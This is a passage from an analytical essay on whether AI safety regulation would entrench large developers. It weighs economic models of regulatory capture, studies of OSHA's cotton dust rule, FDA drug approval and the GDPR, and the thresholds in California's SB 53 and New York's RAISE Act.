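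In *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984) applied the theory to government rules. They argued that a fixed cost matters as much as any other to a newcomer, because a firm deciding whether to enter a market looks at all its costs. They also argued that newcomers are the cheapest rivals to exclude. An established competitor has money sunk in the business and will fight a rule that threatens it, while a firm that hasn't yet opened has little to lose and will spend little on lobbying. This strengthens R Street's worry about entrepreneurs who have nobody to speak for them.

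Salop and colleagues hoped that their condition would help to separate rules that firms had sought for profit from rules that repaired a market failure. If a rule could not plausibly raise rivals' costs enough to benefit its supporters, an investigator could discard the profit explanation. But meeting the condition doesn't prove that firms sought a rule for profit, and the rule could still be a good one. Salop and colleagues noted that a regulation may raise both consumers' welfare and some producers' profits, and that there was little decisive evidence that profit-seeking alone explained safety and environmental laws.

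Their calculations mostly set aside the possibility that a costly requirement improves the product. Salop and Scheffman's earlier paper allows for it, and in that case customers may be better off even at a higher price. A required test that made an AI model more reliable could have this effect. Neither paper counts harm to people who are not customers, which is the harm that most concerns supporters of AI safety rules.

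The model also assumes a single dominant firm, which AI lacks. By R Street's count, five or six companies have traded the lead, and each limits what the others can charge. A rule that all of them can easily afford would leave that competition in place. And if customers can switch to a developer the rule doesn't cover, perhaps one in another country, an incumbent that raised its price would lose them and still have to pay for its tests. Under the theory, there is more reason for suspicion when a rule would exclude the companies that keep prices down.

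### Carpenter's regulator that learns

Besides imposing costs, a safety rule may require an official to decide which products to allow, and those decisions can also favour large firms. Carpenter (2004) argues in *Protection without Capture* that an honest regulator would treat large, old firms better than small, new ones even if every firm had the same political influence and made products of the same quality. The regulator knows the old firms better, large firms tend to reach new markets first, and a delay that a large firm can absorb may ruin a small one.

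He built the model around the approval of new drugs. The regulator wants to keep its reputation for protecting the public, and it doesn't know how dangerous a new drug is. Call the danger μ, the number of people the drug would harm in a given period. Before any trials the regulator knows only that drugs vary, with an average danger m and a variance s. Trials then produce a running total of observed harm, X, which after a time t is

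X(t) = μt + σz(t)

The first term is the drug's real danger, which accumulates over time. The second is luck, and a larger σ means the trials are noisier and the regulator learns less from them.

Having seen a total harm of x, the regulator combines what it believed at the start with what the trials have shown:

estimated danger = (m/s + x/σ²) ÷ (1/s + t/σ²)

remaining uncertainty: S(t) = 1 ÷ (1/s + t/σ²)

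The estimate is a weighted average, and the weight on the trials grows as they continue. The uncertainty shrinks towards zero.

Approving the drug brings the regulator a political payoff, A, which is larger when more patients have the disease and when they, their families and their allies put more pressure on politicians. In the first version of the model, A doesn't depend on which firm made the drug, so the regulator has no preference between firms. Carpenter also assumes that approval is final. In practice the regulator could recall a bad drug, but that would not repair the regulator's reputation.

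If the regulator knew the danger exactly, it would approve any drug for which μ was less than δA, where δ is the rate at which it discounts the future. (Harm of μ in every future period is equivalent to a single loss of μ/δ today.) But it doesn't know, and each further week of trials might reveal something that it would regret missing. It therefore approves only when the estimated danger falls to a stricter limit:

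limit at time t = δA − [S(t)² ÷ 2σ²] × V

V measures how much the regulator's prospects improve with better information, so the whole subtracted term is the value of waiting. Early in a review, the uncertainty S(t) is large, so the regulator waits for very reassuring results. Later it has less to learn, and the limit rises towards δA. Stronger pressure from patients makes A larger, which raises the limit and brings approval sooner.

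So far the model favours no firm. Carpenter then lets firms differ in how carefully they make their products by adding a firm-specific term to the danger of each drug. This term has a variance of 1 for a firm the regulator has never dealt with, but only 1/(1 + M) for a firm with M approved products and no others under review. Larger firms submit more products, so the regulator usually knows them better.

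Suppose, for illustration, that s and σ² are both 1. A newcomer's drug then starts with a variance of 2 (1 for the drug and 1 for the unknown firm), while a drug from a firm with four approved products starts with 1.2. After one period of trials, the variance falls to 0.67 for the newcomer and 0.55 for the familiar firm. The newcomer would need trials a third of a period longer to make the regulator equally certain, even if its drug and factory were just as safe.

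Carpenter proves that, among equally safe firms, those with more past submissions have shorter expected review times. A familiar firm with a somewhat worse record than average can also be approved sooner than an unknown one. The regulator starts with a higher estimate of the danger, but it is surer of that estimate and so has less reason to wait. This holds only if the record isn't too bad and the review is fairly short, because in a long review the regulator learns most of what it needs to know from the trials themselves.

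### Why the first product gets the quickest approval

Carpenter assumes that patients who already have a working treatment stop pressing the regulator for another one, which gives the first drug an advantage. If the first drug for a disease cures a fraction γ₁ of patients, only a fraction 1 − γ₁ are left to lobby for the second. With L patients, the payoff from the second drug is proportional to L × γ₂ × (1 − γ₁).

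Suppose 100,000 people have the disease and the first drug cures 60 percent of them, for a payoff of 60,000. A second drug cures 90 percent, but only 40,000 people still have the disease, so its payoff is 36,000. The regulator has less to gain from approving the second drug and will take longer. This example omits part of the full formula, which also reduces the first drug's payoff if the regulator expects good successors soon. Carpenter shows that early drugs keep some advantage even when later ones keep improving, so long as each improvement is smaller than the last. The advantage shrinks when new drugs arrive quickly.

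Large companies often have the money to enter a new market first, so they get this advantage more often. They also tend to work on more diseases, which gives them more chances to be first.

Carpenter does not rule out capture. In a later version of the formula, he multiplies the payoff by the firm's political clout, which further increases the advantage of being first. A regulator could therefore favour a large company partly because it knows the company's record and partly because the company has allies in Congress.

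He suggests some differences that researchers could look for. If familiarity explains the large firms' advantage, that advantage should shrink or vanish among firms with equal numbers of past submissions. A firm's reputation for safety should affect how quickly it gets approval. The advantage of being first should depend on how well patients have organised, whereas capture theory would lead us to look at how well producers have organised.

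Comparing firms with equal numbers of submissions doesn't clearly show whether an agency favours a company or just knows its products better. Each application lets the agency learn about the company's products, but also gives the company a chance to make friends there. If the company's advantage disappears once we allow for the number of applications, either could explain it. Carpenter's test about patients seems better, because a cosy relationship with producers would not obviously make review times depend on how well patients have organised.

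### Which firms suffer from the regulator's mistakes

In the 2004 model, applications arrive at a steady rate, but real companies decide what to submit and try to guess what the regulator will accept. Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, modelled this as a game between a company and a regulator. The company knows more than the regulator about its product's quality. The company can run up to two tests, and the regulator sees every result. Testing and applying for approval both cost money. After the first test, the company can apply, test again or give up. If the product's quality is x, approval is worth x to the company but only x − k to the regulator, so the regulator wants to approve only products with an expected quality of at least k.

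Suppose a strong product starts with the same prospects as one that has passed three of nine trials, and a weak product with the same prospects as one that has passed two of nine. Let k be 35 percent. (These numbers are invented, but they fit the model's conditions.) After one successful test, the strong product is at four out of ten, or 40 percent, which is above k, while the weak one is at three out of ten, or 30 percent, which is below it. The regulator sees only the one successful test, so it can't tell which kind of product it is judging. If weak products are common, it will turn down some of these early applications to discourage companies from applying with weak ones.

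How many early applications the regulator rejects depends on what testing costs the company. A large company can usually test cheaply because it has run similar tests before. If its product is weak, it is less tempted to apply early, because it can run a second test and hope for a better record. The regulator can therefore approve a larger share of early applications from large companies than from small ones, though some of the large companies' products are still weak. So after short testing, the regulator's wrongful approvals tend to be of large companies' products, and its wrongful rejections tend to be of small companies' products.

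The pattern reverses after long testing. Suppose a product fails its first test and passes its second. A small company that paid for an expensive second test probably had good reason to believe in the product, whereas a large company might have carried on anyway. The regulator therefore trusts the small company's late application more. As a result, it approves more of the small companies' bad products and rejects more of the large companies' good ones.

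This regulator's mistakes after quick reviews would be to let bad products from big companies onto the market and keep good ones from small companies off it, which would look very much like favouritism. Its mistakes after long reviews would look like a grudge against big companies, although its goal was the same throughout.

Carpenter and Ting tested part of this on drugs approved by the U.S. Food and Drug Administration. They treated an approval as a probable mistake if the drug later needed serious new warnings, if another highly developed country withdrew it, or if it was never sold in several such countries. Among larger firms with long development times, those with more experience had fewer probable mistakes, as the model predicts. The evidence for short development times was weaker, and in the printed results the predicted pattern was statistically significant only in a sample of 18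 drugs. They did not test the predictions about wrongful rejections because good drugs that never reached the market are very hard to identify.

They also used the number of experimental drugs a firm had previously developed as an indirect measure of its testing costs. That count is close to Carpenter's earlier measure of familiarity, so their results can't show whether experienced firms did better because they tested more cheaply or because the agency knew them.

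For AI, the most doubtful assumption is that the regulator sees every test. A developer can privately test its AI system on a set of questions, adjust the system, and report only the results it likes. A large company with cheap testing can do this more often, which would make its favourable results less informative than they look. Requiring developers to report failed tests, or having outsiders do the testing, would bring AI closer to the model's assumptions.

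### Influence that brings useful information

A regulator that shuts companies out altogether may end up with worse rules. In *Regulatory capture and quality*, Laurence Tai (2016) models capture as a change in what an official wants, which an industry brings about through costly efforts. Some of these efforts are pure rent-seeking, where the industry spends money to win the official over and the public learns nothing. Others also produce information that makes the policy's effects less uncertain, and the industry has a reason to produce more of it because doing so can sway the official.

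Tai concludes that a legislature should not, in general, choose an official who shares its views exactly and whom no company can sway. It does better with someone whom informative lobbying can influence but who starts out less friendly to the industry than the legislature itself is. Imagine a scale of strictness on which the legislature wants a testing rule to come out at 10. If a careful industry study tends to pull officials two points towards leniency, the legislature can appoint someone who starts at 12. The rule ends up at about 10, and it is a better rule because of the study. (The numbers are only an illustration. Tai's own examples are two rulemakings at the Securities and Exchange Commission.)

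By Carpenter and Moss's definitions, this would be weak capture at most, because the public is better off with the influence than without it. It also shows that an official's change of mind after meeting a company is poor evidence of wrongdoing on its own, since the company may have offered a useful study rather than just hospitality.

The argument fits AI in one respect, because developers know much about their models that officials would struggle to find out alone. But the numerical example assumes that the industry wants leniency. If the concern is that rules will keep out new firms, incumbents will push for strict ones, and the legislature would need an official who starts out more sceptical of regulation than it is. AI companies also disagree with each other, so an official might face pressure in both directions. Hearing from the companies' rivals as well would probably help, because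 a developer has little reason to pay for a study showing that a cheaper test would work as well.

### Where risk grows with capability

Carpenter's theory fits AI best where a developer needs permission before releasing a model, as it would under the licences Altman proposed in 2023. Amodei's request for a federal power to block models that fail safety tests comes close to such a requirement. The theory applies much less to a law that only requires a company to publish its safety plans, because no official decides how long to wait before approving a model. The theory also assumes that approval is final. This holds better for an open-weight model, which a company can't recall once thousands of people have downloaded it, than for a model that the company runs on its own computers and can switch off.

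A more serious difficulty is that Carpenter treats a product's danger as independent of its quality. That is reasonable for many drugs, whose side effects have little to do with how well they cure the disease, but in AI models danger and quality often increase together. A model that is better at finding software flaws is more useful both to people who repair them and to people who exploit them. An honest regulator would then have reason to spend longest on the most capable models, which often come from the largest companies.

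A firm's good record with earlier models does little to shorten testing if its new model can do things the earlier ones could not. In the earlier example, the drug's own variance was 1, and the familiar firm needed a third of a period less testing than the newcomer. Suppose instead that the product is a frontier model with abilities nobody has examined before, and that its variance is 10. The familiar firm now starts at 10.2 and the newcomer at 11, so by the formula for uncertainty the familiar firm's advantage shrinks to less than a hundredth of a period. Even the familiar firm would need about 1.74 periods to bring its frontier model to the certainty that the newcomer's ordinary product reached in 1.33.

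These figures depend on the variances chosen, and a regulator might think that successive AI models from one company are much alike. Still, the model can favour either side. Established developers will get quicker decisions if most of the regulator's uncertainty is about the company, but if most of it is about new capabilities, a small company with an ordinary AI model could easily get its decision first. Being first to market may also be less of an advantage in AI, because Carpenter found that the advantage shrinks when new products arrive quickly.

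The same distinction affects whether small companies should have to test at all. For the public, a test is worthwhile if the harm it prevents is greater than its cost, F, regardless of the company's revenue, R. Suppose a $10 million test would prevent $15 million of expected harm from the model of the company with $10 billion in revenue. If the harm depends on what the model can do, and the model of the company with $50 million in revenue can do the same things, testing that model also prevents $15 million of expected harm. The test is therefore worthwhile even though it takes 20 percent of the smaller company's revenue.

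But suppose the harm comes from ordinary mistakes, such as bad advice to customers, and grows in proportion to sales. The small company sells 1/200th as much, so testing its model would prevent only $75,000 of harm at a cost of $10 million. Requiring the test would be unreasonable, and an incumbent that insisted on it would deserve some suspicion. A complete calculation would also include what customers lose if the small company closes and its competitors raise their prices. In a close case, those losses could make the test not worth requiring even where the danger depends on capability.

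An exemption for small companies makes sense for harms that grow with sales but is risky for harms that grow with capability. A law could instead exempt less capable models, whoever makes them, though legislators would need a practical measure of capability, such as a compute threshold. Most start-ups would be exempt, since few train frontier models. Those facing the full cost of compliance would be well-funded challengers trying to catch up with the leaders. These are the companies an incumbent would most like to stop, and also the small companies whose models a safety regulator has most reason to test.

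A government could reduce this conflict by paying for the tests itself. The cost F would fall for every company, the small company's burden would fall the most as a share of revenue, and the tests would catch as many dangers as before. But the small company would still have to wait for the results. If it had six months of cash left, a five-month review could put it out of business even though the tests were free.

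## What studies of older safety and privacy rules found

Economists have studied how several older safety and privacy rules affected small firms. The small firms often lost ground, as the theory of fixed costs predicts. The rules differed much more in whether they reduced the harm that prompted them and whether large firms had wanted them. Those differences matter more to a charge of capture than the small firms' losses do.

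### Workplace and environmental rules

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began regulating American factories in the 1970s. In *Predation through Regulation* (1987), the economists Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas asked who had borne the cost. They separated a rule's direct effects, such as safer work and higher costs, from the indirect effects that arise when the rule hits some firms or workers harder than others. They found that the losses in wages and profits fell more heavily on small firms and on industries in the southern states, and concluded that regulation had become "a predatory device" for enriching some firms at the expense of their rivals.

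Bartel and Thomas knew that other scholars would call these uneven effects "entirely innocent by-products" of the pursuit of safety and clean air. In a passage that Carpenter and Moss quote, Bartel and Thomas rejected that defence for two reasons. They argued that the agencies' enforcement had made the effects more uneven than necessary, and had sometimes created the unevenness for political purposes. They also argued that Congress had shown no interest in monitoring the agencies, despite growing evidence that they were inefficient. Bartel and Thomas suspected that politicians cared mainly about the uneven effects.

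Carpenter and Moss cite this article as an example of scholars drawing sweeping conclusions from statistical correlations. They compare it to a murder case in which neighbours heard a father and son arguing bitterly a few days before the father was killed. The police should talk to the son, but no court should convict him on that evidence alone. Carpenter and Moss also object that scholars move too quickly from suspecting capture to recommending deregulation. Their example is a 2002 article by the World Bank economist Simeon Djankov and others, which compared rules on starting a business across many countries and concluded that they had no visible social benefit. Djankov and his World Bank colleagues then set up a programme to get governments to loosen these rules.

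The point about enforcement is the better of Bartel and Thomas's two reasons, because fixed costs alone don't explain why inspectors would go easy on large firms. But this pattern may have an innocent explanation. Gray (1986), in *The Impact of OSHA and EPA Regulation on Productivity*, found that both agencies aimed their enforcement at the industries that were doing worst at meeting the rules' goals. If small firms and southern factories were further behind, an honest inspector would also have visited them more often. Gray's finding doesn't refute Bartel and Thomas, because it concerns industries, not large and small firms within them. Bartel and Thomas's second reason is weak, because Congress neglects many agencies that nobody has captured.

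The safety benefits seem to have been small. Bartel and Thomas's *OSHA Enforcement, Industrial Compliance and Workplace Injuries* (1982) found that inspections reduced injuries, but 10 percent more inspections went with only about 0.4 percent fewer lost workdays (an elasticity of −0.04). Gray found no significant benefit. The economist Kip Viscusi, in his part of Viscusi, DeMuth and Burnley's *Health and Safety Regulation* (1994), wrote that OSHA inspectors visited firms about as often as Halley's comet passes and imposed very low fines.

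These results make it hard to defend the uneven costs as necessary for safer factories. They also make OSHA look like a poor tool for predation, since a large firm that wanted to ruin its competitors would presumably want inspectors to visit them. According to Viscusi and colleagues, firms also strongly resisted the new agencies. The evidence supports Bartel and Thomas's claim that the burden was uneven, and gives some reason to think the rules were poor value. To show predation, they would also need evidence that large firms had worked to make the burden uneven.

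### Cotton dust

OSHA's rule on cotton dust is a better test, because the record covers the disease, the cost and the lobbying. Workers who breathe the dust for years can develop byssinosis, or brown lung. The first symptoms are a tight chest and breathlessness on Monday mornings. These go away if the worker leaves the dust, but the disease can end in permanent disability. In 1978 OSHA lowered the limit on dust in the air from 1,000 micrograms per cubic metre to 200 where workers made yarn and 750 where they wove it.

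Byssinosis nearly disappeared among cotton textile workers after OSHA's cotton dust rule. According to the agency's own review, *Occupational Exposure to Cotton Dust* (2000), about 20 percent of these workers had the disease in the early 1970s, 12 percent had it just before the rule, and about 0.68 percent had it by the time of the review. The number of sick workers fell from 50,000 in 1970 to 12,000 in 1978 and then to about 700, partly because the workforce shrank.

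This was better than OSHA had expected. The agency had relied on a study of 3,000 textile workers, which suggested that 13 percent of yarn workers would still have symptoms at the new limit if employers did nothing else. So the rule also required medical checks, and transfers for workers who were getting ill.

The rule also cost much less than forecast. OSHA had predicted $550 million in capital spending, in 1977 dollars, but the mills spent $153 million. The agency had expected them to add ventilation to their old machines, but they bought modern ones that produced more cloth and less dust. The campaigning group Public Citizen says in *Five Rules That Save Workers Lives* that the new machines were on average seven times as fast as the old ones.

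Viscusi (1984) agreed that the rule had improved workers' health as expected and had cost far less than people feared, but he thought it still cost much more than its results were worth and that there were much cheaper ways to get similar results. He wrote in the 1994 volume that taping up leaks in the ducts, testing workers' lungs and moving people between jobs would have achieved most of the health gains. He also questioned whether it was worth spending several hundred thousand dollars to prevent each case of partial or total disability. That figure is compatible with OSHA's, because many of the workers OSHA counted probably had mild symptoms rather than disabilities.

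The evidence on small firms conflicts. Feroz, Haag and Raab (1995), in *Economic Consequences of OSHA Cotton Dust Regulation*, followed textile companies in a database of American corporate accounts from 1974 to 1991. The number of large companies fell from 21 to 16, or 24 percent, and the number of small ones from 81 to 46, or 43 percent. They also compared each group's revenue with its assets, equity and costs in each year, and found that the surviving companies had become more efficient, especially the large ones. They concluded that the cotton dust rule had helped large companies more.

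Their figures for clothing makers complicate this. Feroz and colleagues treated clothing makers as subject to the rule, but the dust limits in force applied to spinning and weaving, so clothing makers are better seen as a rough comparison group. The number of large clothing companies fell by 48 percent and the number of small ones by 46 percent. Small textile companies disappeared no faster than small clothing companies, but large textile companies survived unusually well. The rule may have helped them, but so may their greater ability to withstand imports, and the difference is based on a few dozen companies. Some of the companies that left the data had merged or changed their main business, and the number of textile companies was already falling before the rule took effect.

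OSHA, by contrast, reported that the number of cotton-using textile firms with fewer than 20 employees rose by 55 percent between 1990 and 1996. OSHA was judging its own rule, and it didn't estimate how many such firms there would have been without the rule. But both sets of figures could be right, because the companies in Feroz and colleagues' database are usually much larger than a workshop with 15 employees, and the rule may have burdened medium-sized mills with old machines more than tiny new ones. This would fit the pattern Trebbi found in compliance staffing.

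Textile manufacturers bitterly opposed OSHA's cotton dust rule, as did President Carter's own economists. *OSHA's Cotton Dust Standard*, from the Cry Wolf Project, quotes an opponent who described the fight as part of "the unending war of a free people". The industry's trade association took OSHA to the Supreme Court, arguing that the agency should have weighed the rule's costs against its benefits, and lost in 1981. The unions had also sued, because they thought parts of the rule were too weak.

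Feroz and colleagues describe two stock-price studies that disagree about whether investors expected the rule to help the companies fighting it. Michael Maloney and Robert McCormick looked at 14 textile companies around 1980, when the rule came into effect, and found unusually high returns. John Hughes, Wesley Magat and William Ricks looked at 17 events in the rule's history and found that cotton companies had lost about 23 percent of their market value. The second study covers more of the history, and it fits better with the companies' decision to take the rule to the Supreme Court, since companies don't usually do that when they expect to gain from a rule.

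### Industries that fight a rule and then defend it

Within a few years the textile industry had changed its mind about the cotton dust rule. When the Reagan administration reconsidered it, the largest manufacturers had already complied, and they joined the unions in asking to keep it. OSHA recorded in the amended rule, *Occupational Exposure to Cotton Dust* (1985), that the trade association and the main textile union both wanted the dust limits left unchanged. In the 2000 review, everyone who commented wanted to keep the rule.

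In a 1992 book that Carpenter and Moss quote, Viscusi wrote that the large firms had presumably stopped asking for changes out of self-interest, because the capital cost of complying kept newcomers out.

Suppose a rule requires a mill to spend $5 million on new equipment. Before the mill spends the money, defeating the rule would save it $5 million. Afterwards, repeal would refund nothing, but it would let a competitor with old machines avoid the same expense. An owner who cares only about profit should therefore fight the rule before buying the equipment and defend it afterwards, whether or not the rule protects anyone's lungs.

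Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule can last, and opposition to it can fade, for reasons unrelated to capture. People may never try to change it. American institutions also make change difficult, since a bill must pass both houses of Congress and may face a Senate filibuster or a presidential veto. Or the public may like the rule. They cite a Harris poll in which 54 percent of Americans wanted stricter regulation of workplace health and safety, and 70 percent wanted stricter regulation of drug safety.

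Viscusi has a stronger case on cotton dust than Carpenter and Moss allow. OSHA reopened the rule, held hearings in three cities and heard 70 witnesses, so the manufacturers had an excellent opportunity to ask for looser limits. Inertia is a poor explanation for their choice to support the existing ones.

But his explanation also has a problem, because the machines that met the dust limits were much more productive. New firms would probably have bought them even without the rule, so requiring them could hardly have kept those firms out. The rule mainly burdened established mills that still had old machines.

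The industry also helped make compliance easier. Its trade association joined the union and government scientists on a task force that looked for ways to wash cotton so that its dust no longer harmed the lungs. OSHA then exempted cotton washed in those ways from most of the rule. An industry using the rule to keep out new competitors would have had little reason to help find a way around it that any competitor could use.

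The manufacturers may have defended the limits because they didn't want to compete with mills that had never paid to clean their air. They may also have found the rule less trouble than they had feared, or been glad to have fewer sick employees. The record fits all of these motives, and the manufacturers could easily have had all of them at once.

Public Citizen says that several other worker safety rules, like the cotton dust rule, were controversial at first but now have nearly universal approval from the industries they cover. The group campaigns for such rules, so it may have chosen the successes. Even so, this history is a serious objection to citing an industry's present support for a rule as proof that the industry obtained it. The industry's support for the cotton dust rule in 1983, for example, cannot have caused OSHA to issue it in 1978.

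The objection has a limit, because firms can capture the decision to keep a rule even if they fought its adoption. If the large manufacturers' support for the old rule prevented a better one from replacing it in 1983, that would fit Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture fairly well. Viscusi's cheaper mix of taped ducts, lung tests and job rotation is the obvious candidate for a better rule. But it might have left more dust in the air, and workers had reasons to dislike it. OSHA heard that some employees avoided medical examinations because they feared being moved to lower-paid jobs. The unions also wanted to keep the existing limits, and they had nothing to gain from keeping out new mills.

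Sometimes an industry supports a rule from the start. In the early 1980s OSHA proposed that manufacturers label dangerous chemicals, and chemical industry groups and unions backed it. According to Viscusi and colleagues, the companies wanted one national rule instead of many different state ones. The White House budget office rejected the proposal in 1982 because it thought the costs exceeded the benefits. When OSHA appealed, Viscusi did his own analysis. Under four sets of assumptions, the rule would cost between $5,300 and $27,900 for each injury prevented (counting a serious illness as several injuries), and workers seemed to value avoiding an injury at $23,000 to $35,000. The benefits clearly exceeded the costs in three of the four cases and came close in the other. So the rule was probably worth having, even though the companies supported it out of self-interest.

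### Drug approval

The strongest evidence that a safety rule can enrich large firms comes from drug regulation. In *Regulation and Firm Size*, Thomas (1990) estimated how Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation affected companies of different sizes, measured by research spending. To separate the effect of regulation from other changes, he compared American companies with trends in Britain. Drug research might have become less productive everywhere as scientists used up the easier discoveries, and such a slowdown would have affected Britain too.

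Small American companies suffered what Thomas called "devastating" falls in research productivity. The largest companies' productivity fell only moderately, and they apparently gained more from selling in a less competitive market than they lost in research. Salop and Scheffman described this outcome.

Thomas had also co-written *Predation through Regulation*, but his drug results can be explained without companies using regulation against their rivals. Carpenter's model of an honest regulator also predicts that large companies will do better. The FDA's caution can also be explained without the companies. An FDA official once told Viscusi that nobody would blame him for approving a good drug slowly, but that people would blame him for approving the next thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe birth defects. An official with that worry will ask for more trials, and large companies have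 the money to wait for the results. According to Viscusi and colleagues, the drugs that the FDA approved in 1989 had waited almost three years on average.

We also can't tell from research output and sales whether the regulation was good for patients. That depends on how many people it saved from dangerous or useless drugs, and how many went without a good drug because a small company never developed it. Drug approval therefore supports Bartel and Thomas on how large an advantage big firms can get from regulation. It also supports Carpenter and Moss on what we can infer from that advantage, because the large companies' gains don't show whether they lobbied for the rules or dreaded them.

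### The European privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, made it riskier and more expensive to handle personal data. Websites often share this data with vendors, outside companies whose software shows ads, counts visitors or loads content. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) measured how many vendors websites used before and after that date.

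In the week after the law took effect, websites' use of vendors fell by 15 percent for visitors in the EU. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so market concentration rose by 17 percent, and Google and Facebook gained relative to other vendors. The overall effects had faded by the end of 2018 but persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators had watched most closely.

An earlier draft by Johnson and colleagues attributed the change to websites' choices of vendor, not to changes in what users did. This differs from the drug market, where companies had to satisfy a regulator. In a 2020 presentation, Johnson and colleagues suggested that larger vendors might have more resources for compliance, or that websites might prefer them because their products were better. A website owner worried about a fine can reasonably drop an obscure vendor and keep Google. If thousands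 of owners do the same, the market becomes more concentrated even without lobbying.

Small websites also lost visits, and their losses lasted longer. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) covers 6,387 websites and more than 2.6 trillion visits. It estimates that the law reduced weekly visits by 4.88 percent after three months and by 10.02 percent after eighteen. The smallest websites were among the worst affected, although almost a quarter of all the sites gained visitors. The losses grew with enforcement, not with the compliance deadline. A study of only the first few months would have overestimated the lasting effect on vendors and underestimated the effect on visits.

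It is less clear that Europeans got much privacy in return. The law did make websites more open about what they were doing. *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (2018) found that 4.9 percent more websites had privacy policies or told users about cookies, the small files that can identify a returning visitor. But *Before and after GDPR* (2021), which examined apps in the British version of Google's app store, found no large effect on how third-party trackers were distributed among them.

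An economist who studies competition would see the 15 percent fall in vendor use as a loss of customers for small vendors, while a privacy campaigner would see that fewer companies received data about each visitor, which was the purpose of the law. The loss to small vendors and the gain in privacy were partly the same event, and both had largely faded by the end of the year.

Even so, *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of the research, describes the law's main winners as companies that specialise in pervasive tracking, such as Facebook and Google, and concludes that the law has increasingly disadvantaged small and medium-sized firms. But *Before and after GDPR* suggests that some small tracking companies compete with the leaders partly because regulators and the public watch them less closely, and that users' privacy suffers as a result. If so,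 uneven enforcement has sometimes favoured small firms, the reverse of what Bartel and Thomas saw in American factories.

Critics of regulation can fairly cite the GDPR as a warning, because the well-meant law strengthened some of the companies that many people most wanted to restrain. It is much weaker evidence of predation. Websites' own choices are enough to explain why Google's market share rose, and the rise doesn't show what Google wanted from European lawmakers.

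### What carries over to AI

The drug and privacy studies give reason to expect that a costly AI safety rule would burden the small developers it covers more than the large ones, so finding that effect after a law had passed would be weak evidence of capture. However, a law that covers only frontier models would apply to few start-ups, whereas the older rules covered very many small firms. Most textile companies under the cotton dust rule were small businesses, and the GDPR applies to millions of websites.

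The privacy results also suggest that small AI companies could lose customers under a safety law even if it exempted them. A hospital or bank that feared liability for a faulty AI system might choose the best-known supplier, just as website owners kept the best-known vendors. This is more likely under a law that makes the customer responsible than under one that only requires developers to test their models.

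OSHA's cost estimate for its cotton dust rule was more than three times too high because it assumed that mills would keep their old machines. Forecasts of the cost of AI safety rules may also be too high, since developers might find cheaper ways to test their models, perhaps by automating much of the work. But the mills' cleaner machines happened to be faster too. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't make it better at translating or writing code, so developers can't count on recovering the cost.

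Measuring the benefit will often be harder. Doctors could count workers with byssinosis before and after the rule, but nobody can count the AI catastrophes that a rule has prevented, especially if there were none before it. Researchers would have to use indirect measures, such as how many dangerous abilities testers find before release, much as privacy researchers counted trackers because they couldn't observe the harm. Measurement will be easier for everyday harms like fraud, because researchers can count the victims. Comparisons between countries may also be less useful than they were for Thomas, since a developer that changes its model to satisfy one government may sell the changed model everywhere.

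AI regulators may also depend on the industry's expertise, as OSHA did. The agency took about 400 of its first exposure limits from an outside body whose committee of fifteen consisted mainly of industry scientists, and in the 1980s it adopted the body's newer limits too. Viscusi and colleagues considered the newer limits attractive on balance but warned that continuing to rely on the industry's recommendations "would all but ensure the long-run capture of OSHA". A government with few AI specialists could easily come to rely in the same way on tests designed by the leading developers, and those tests might be good at first.

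The history of reluctant industries does little to clear AI companies of the suspicion that they want rules for their own protection, because some of them asked for regulation before it existed. OpenAI requested licensing in 2023, whereas the textile industry sued over its rule. But the mills later defended that rule, which may be relevant. An AI company that already tests its models for dangerous abilities is much like a mill that has already bought its new machines. A law requiring the tests would cost it little and an unprepared competitor a lot, so it has a selfish reason to support the law even before the law exists. The mills also had a selfish reason to defend their rule, which had almost eliminated brown lung.

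## Which developers AI safety laws cover and what compliance costs

The cotton dust rule applied to mills of every size, but most AI safety laws apply only to developers who used more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model. Several also have a revenue or spending threshold. Miller's worry about a ten-person start-up that can't staff a compliance programme therefore applies only if a law would require the start-up to have one.

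### The American state laws

California's legislature passed the first of these bills, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, includes the text as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The bill would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It would also have covered some models made by fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new data, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Coverage did not depend on the developer's revenue.

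SB 1047 would have placed heavy duties on developers. Before training a model, the bill required them to secure it against theft, build a way to shut it down completely, and write a detailed safety protocol. Before release, they had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and they could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. From 2026, they would also have needed a yearly outside audit.

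California did enact a much milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", those that together with their affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new frontier model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

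Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties under SB 53. They must publish a short report on each new model, with facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and they may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or punish whistleblowers. The law does not let the state stop a release. Civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers, but an employee of any frontier developer can sue over retaliation.

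New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter. According to JD Supra, it first defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing for such models. It also covered some smaller models trained on a larger model's output. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment in March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

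As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still differs from California's law in a few ways. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, exempts academic research at accredited New York universities, and requires large developers to register with a new state office and pay its running costs.

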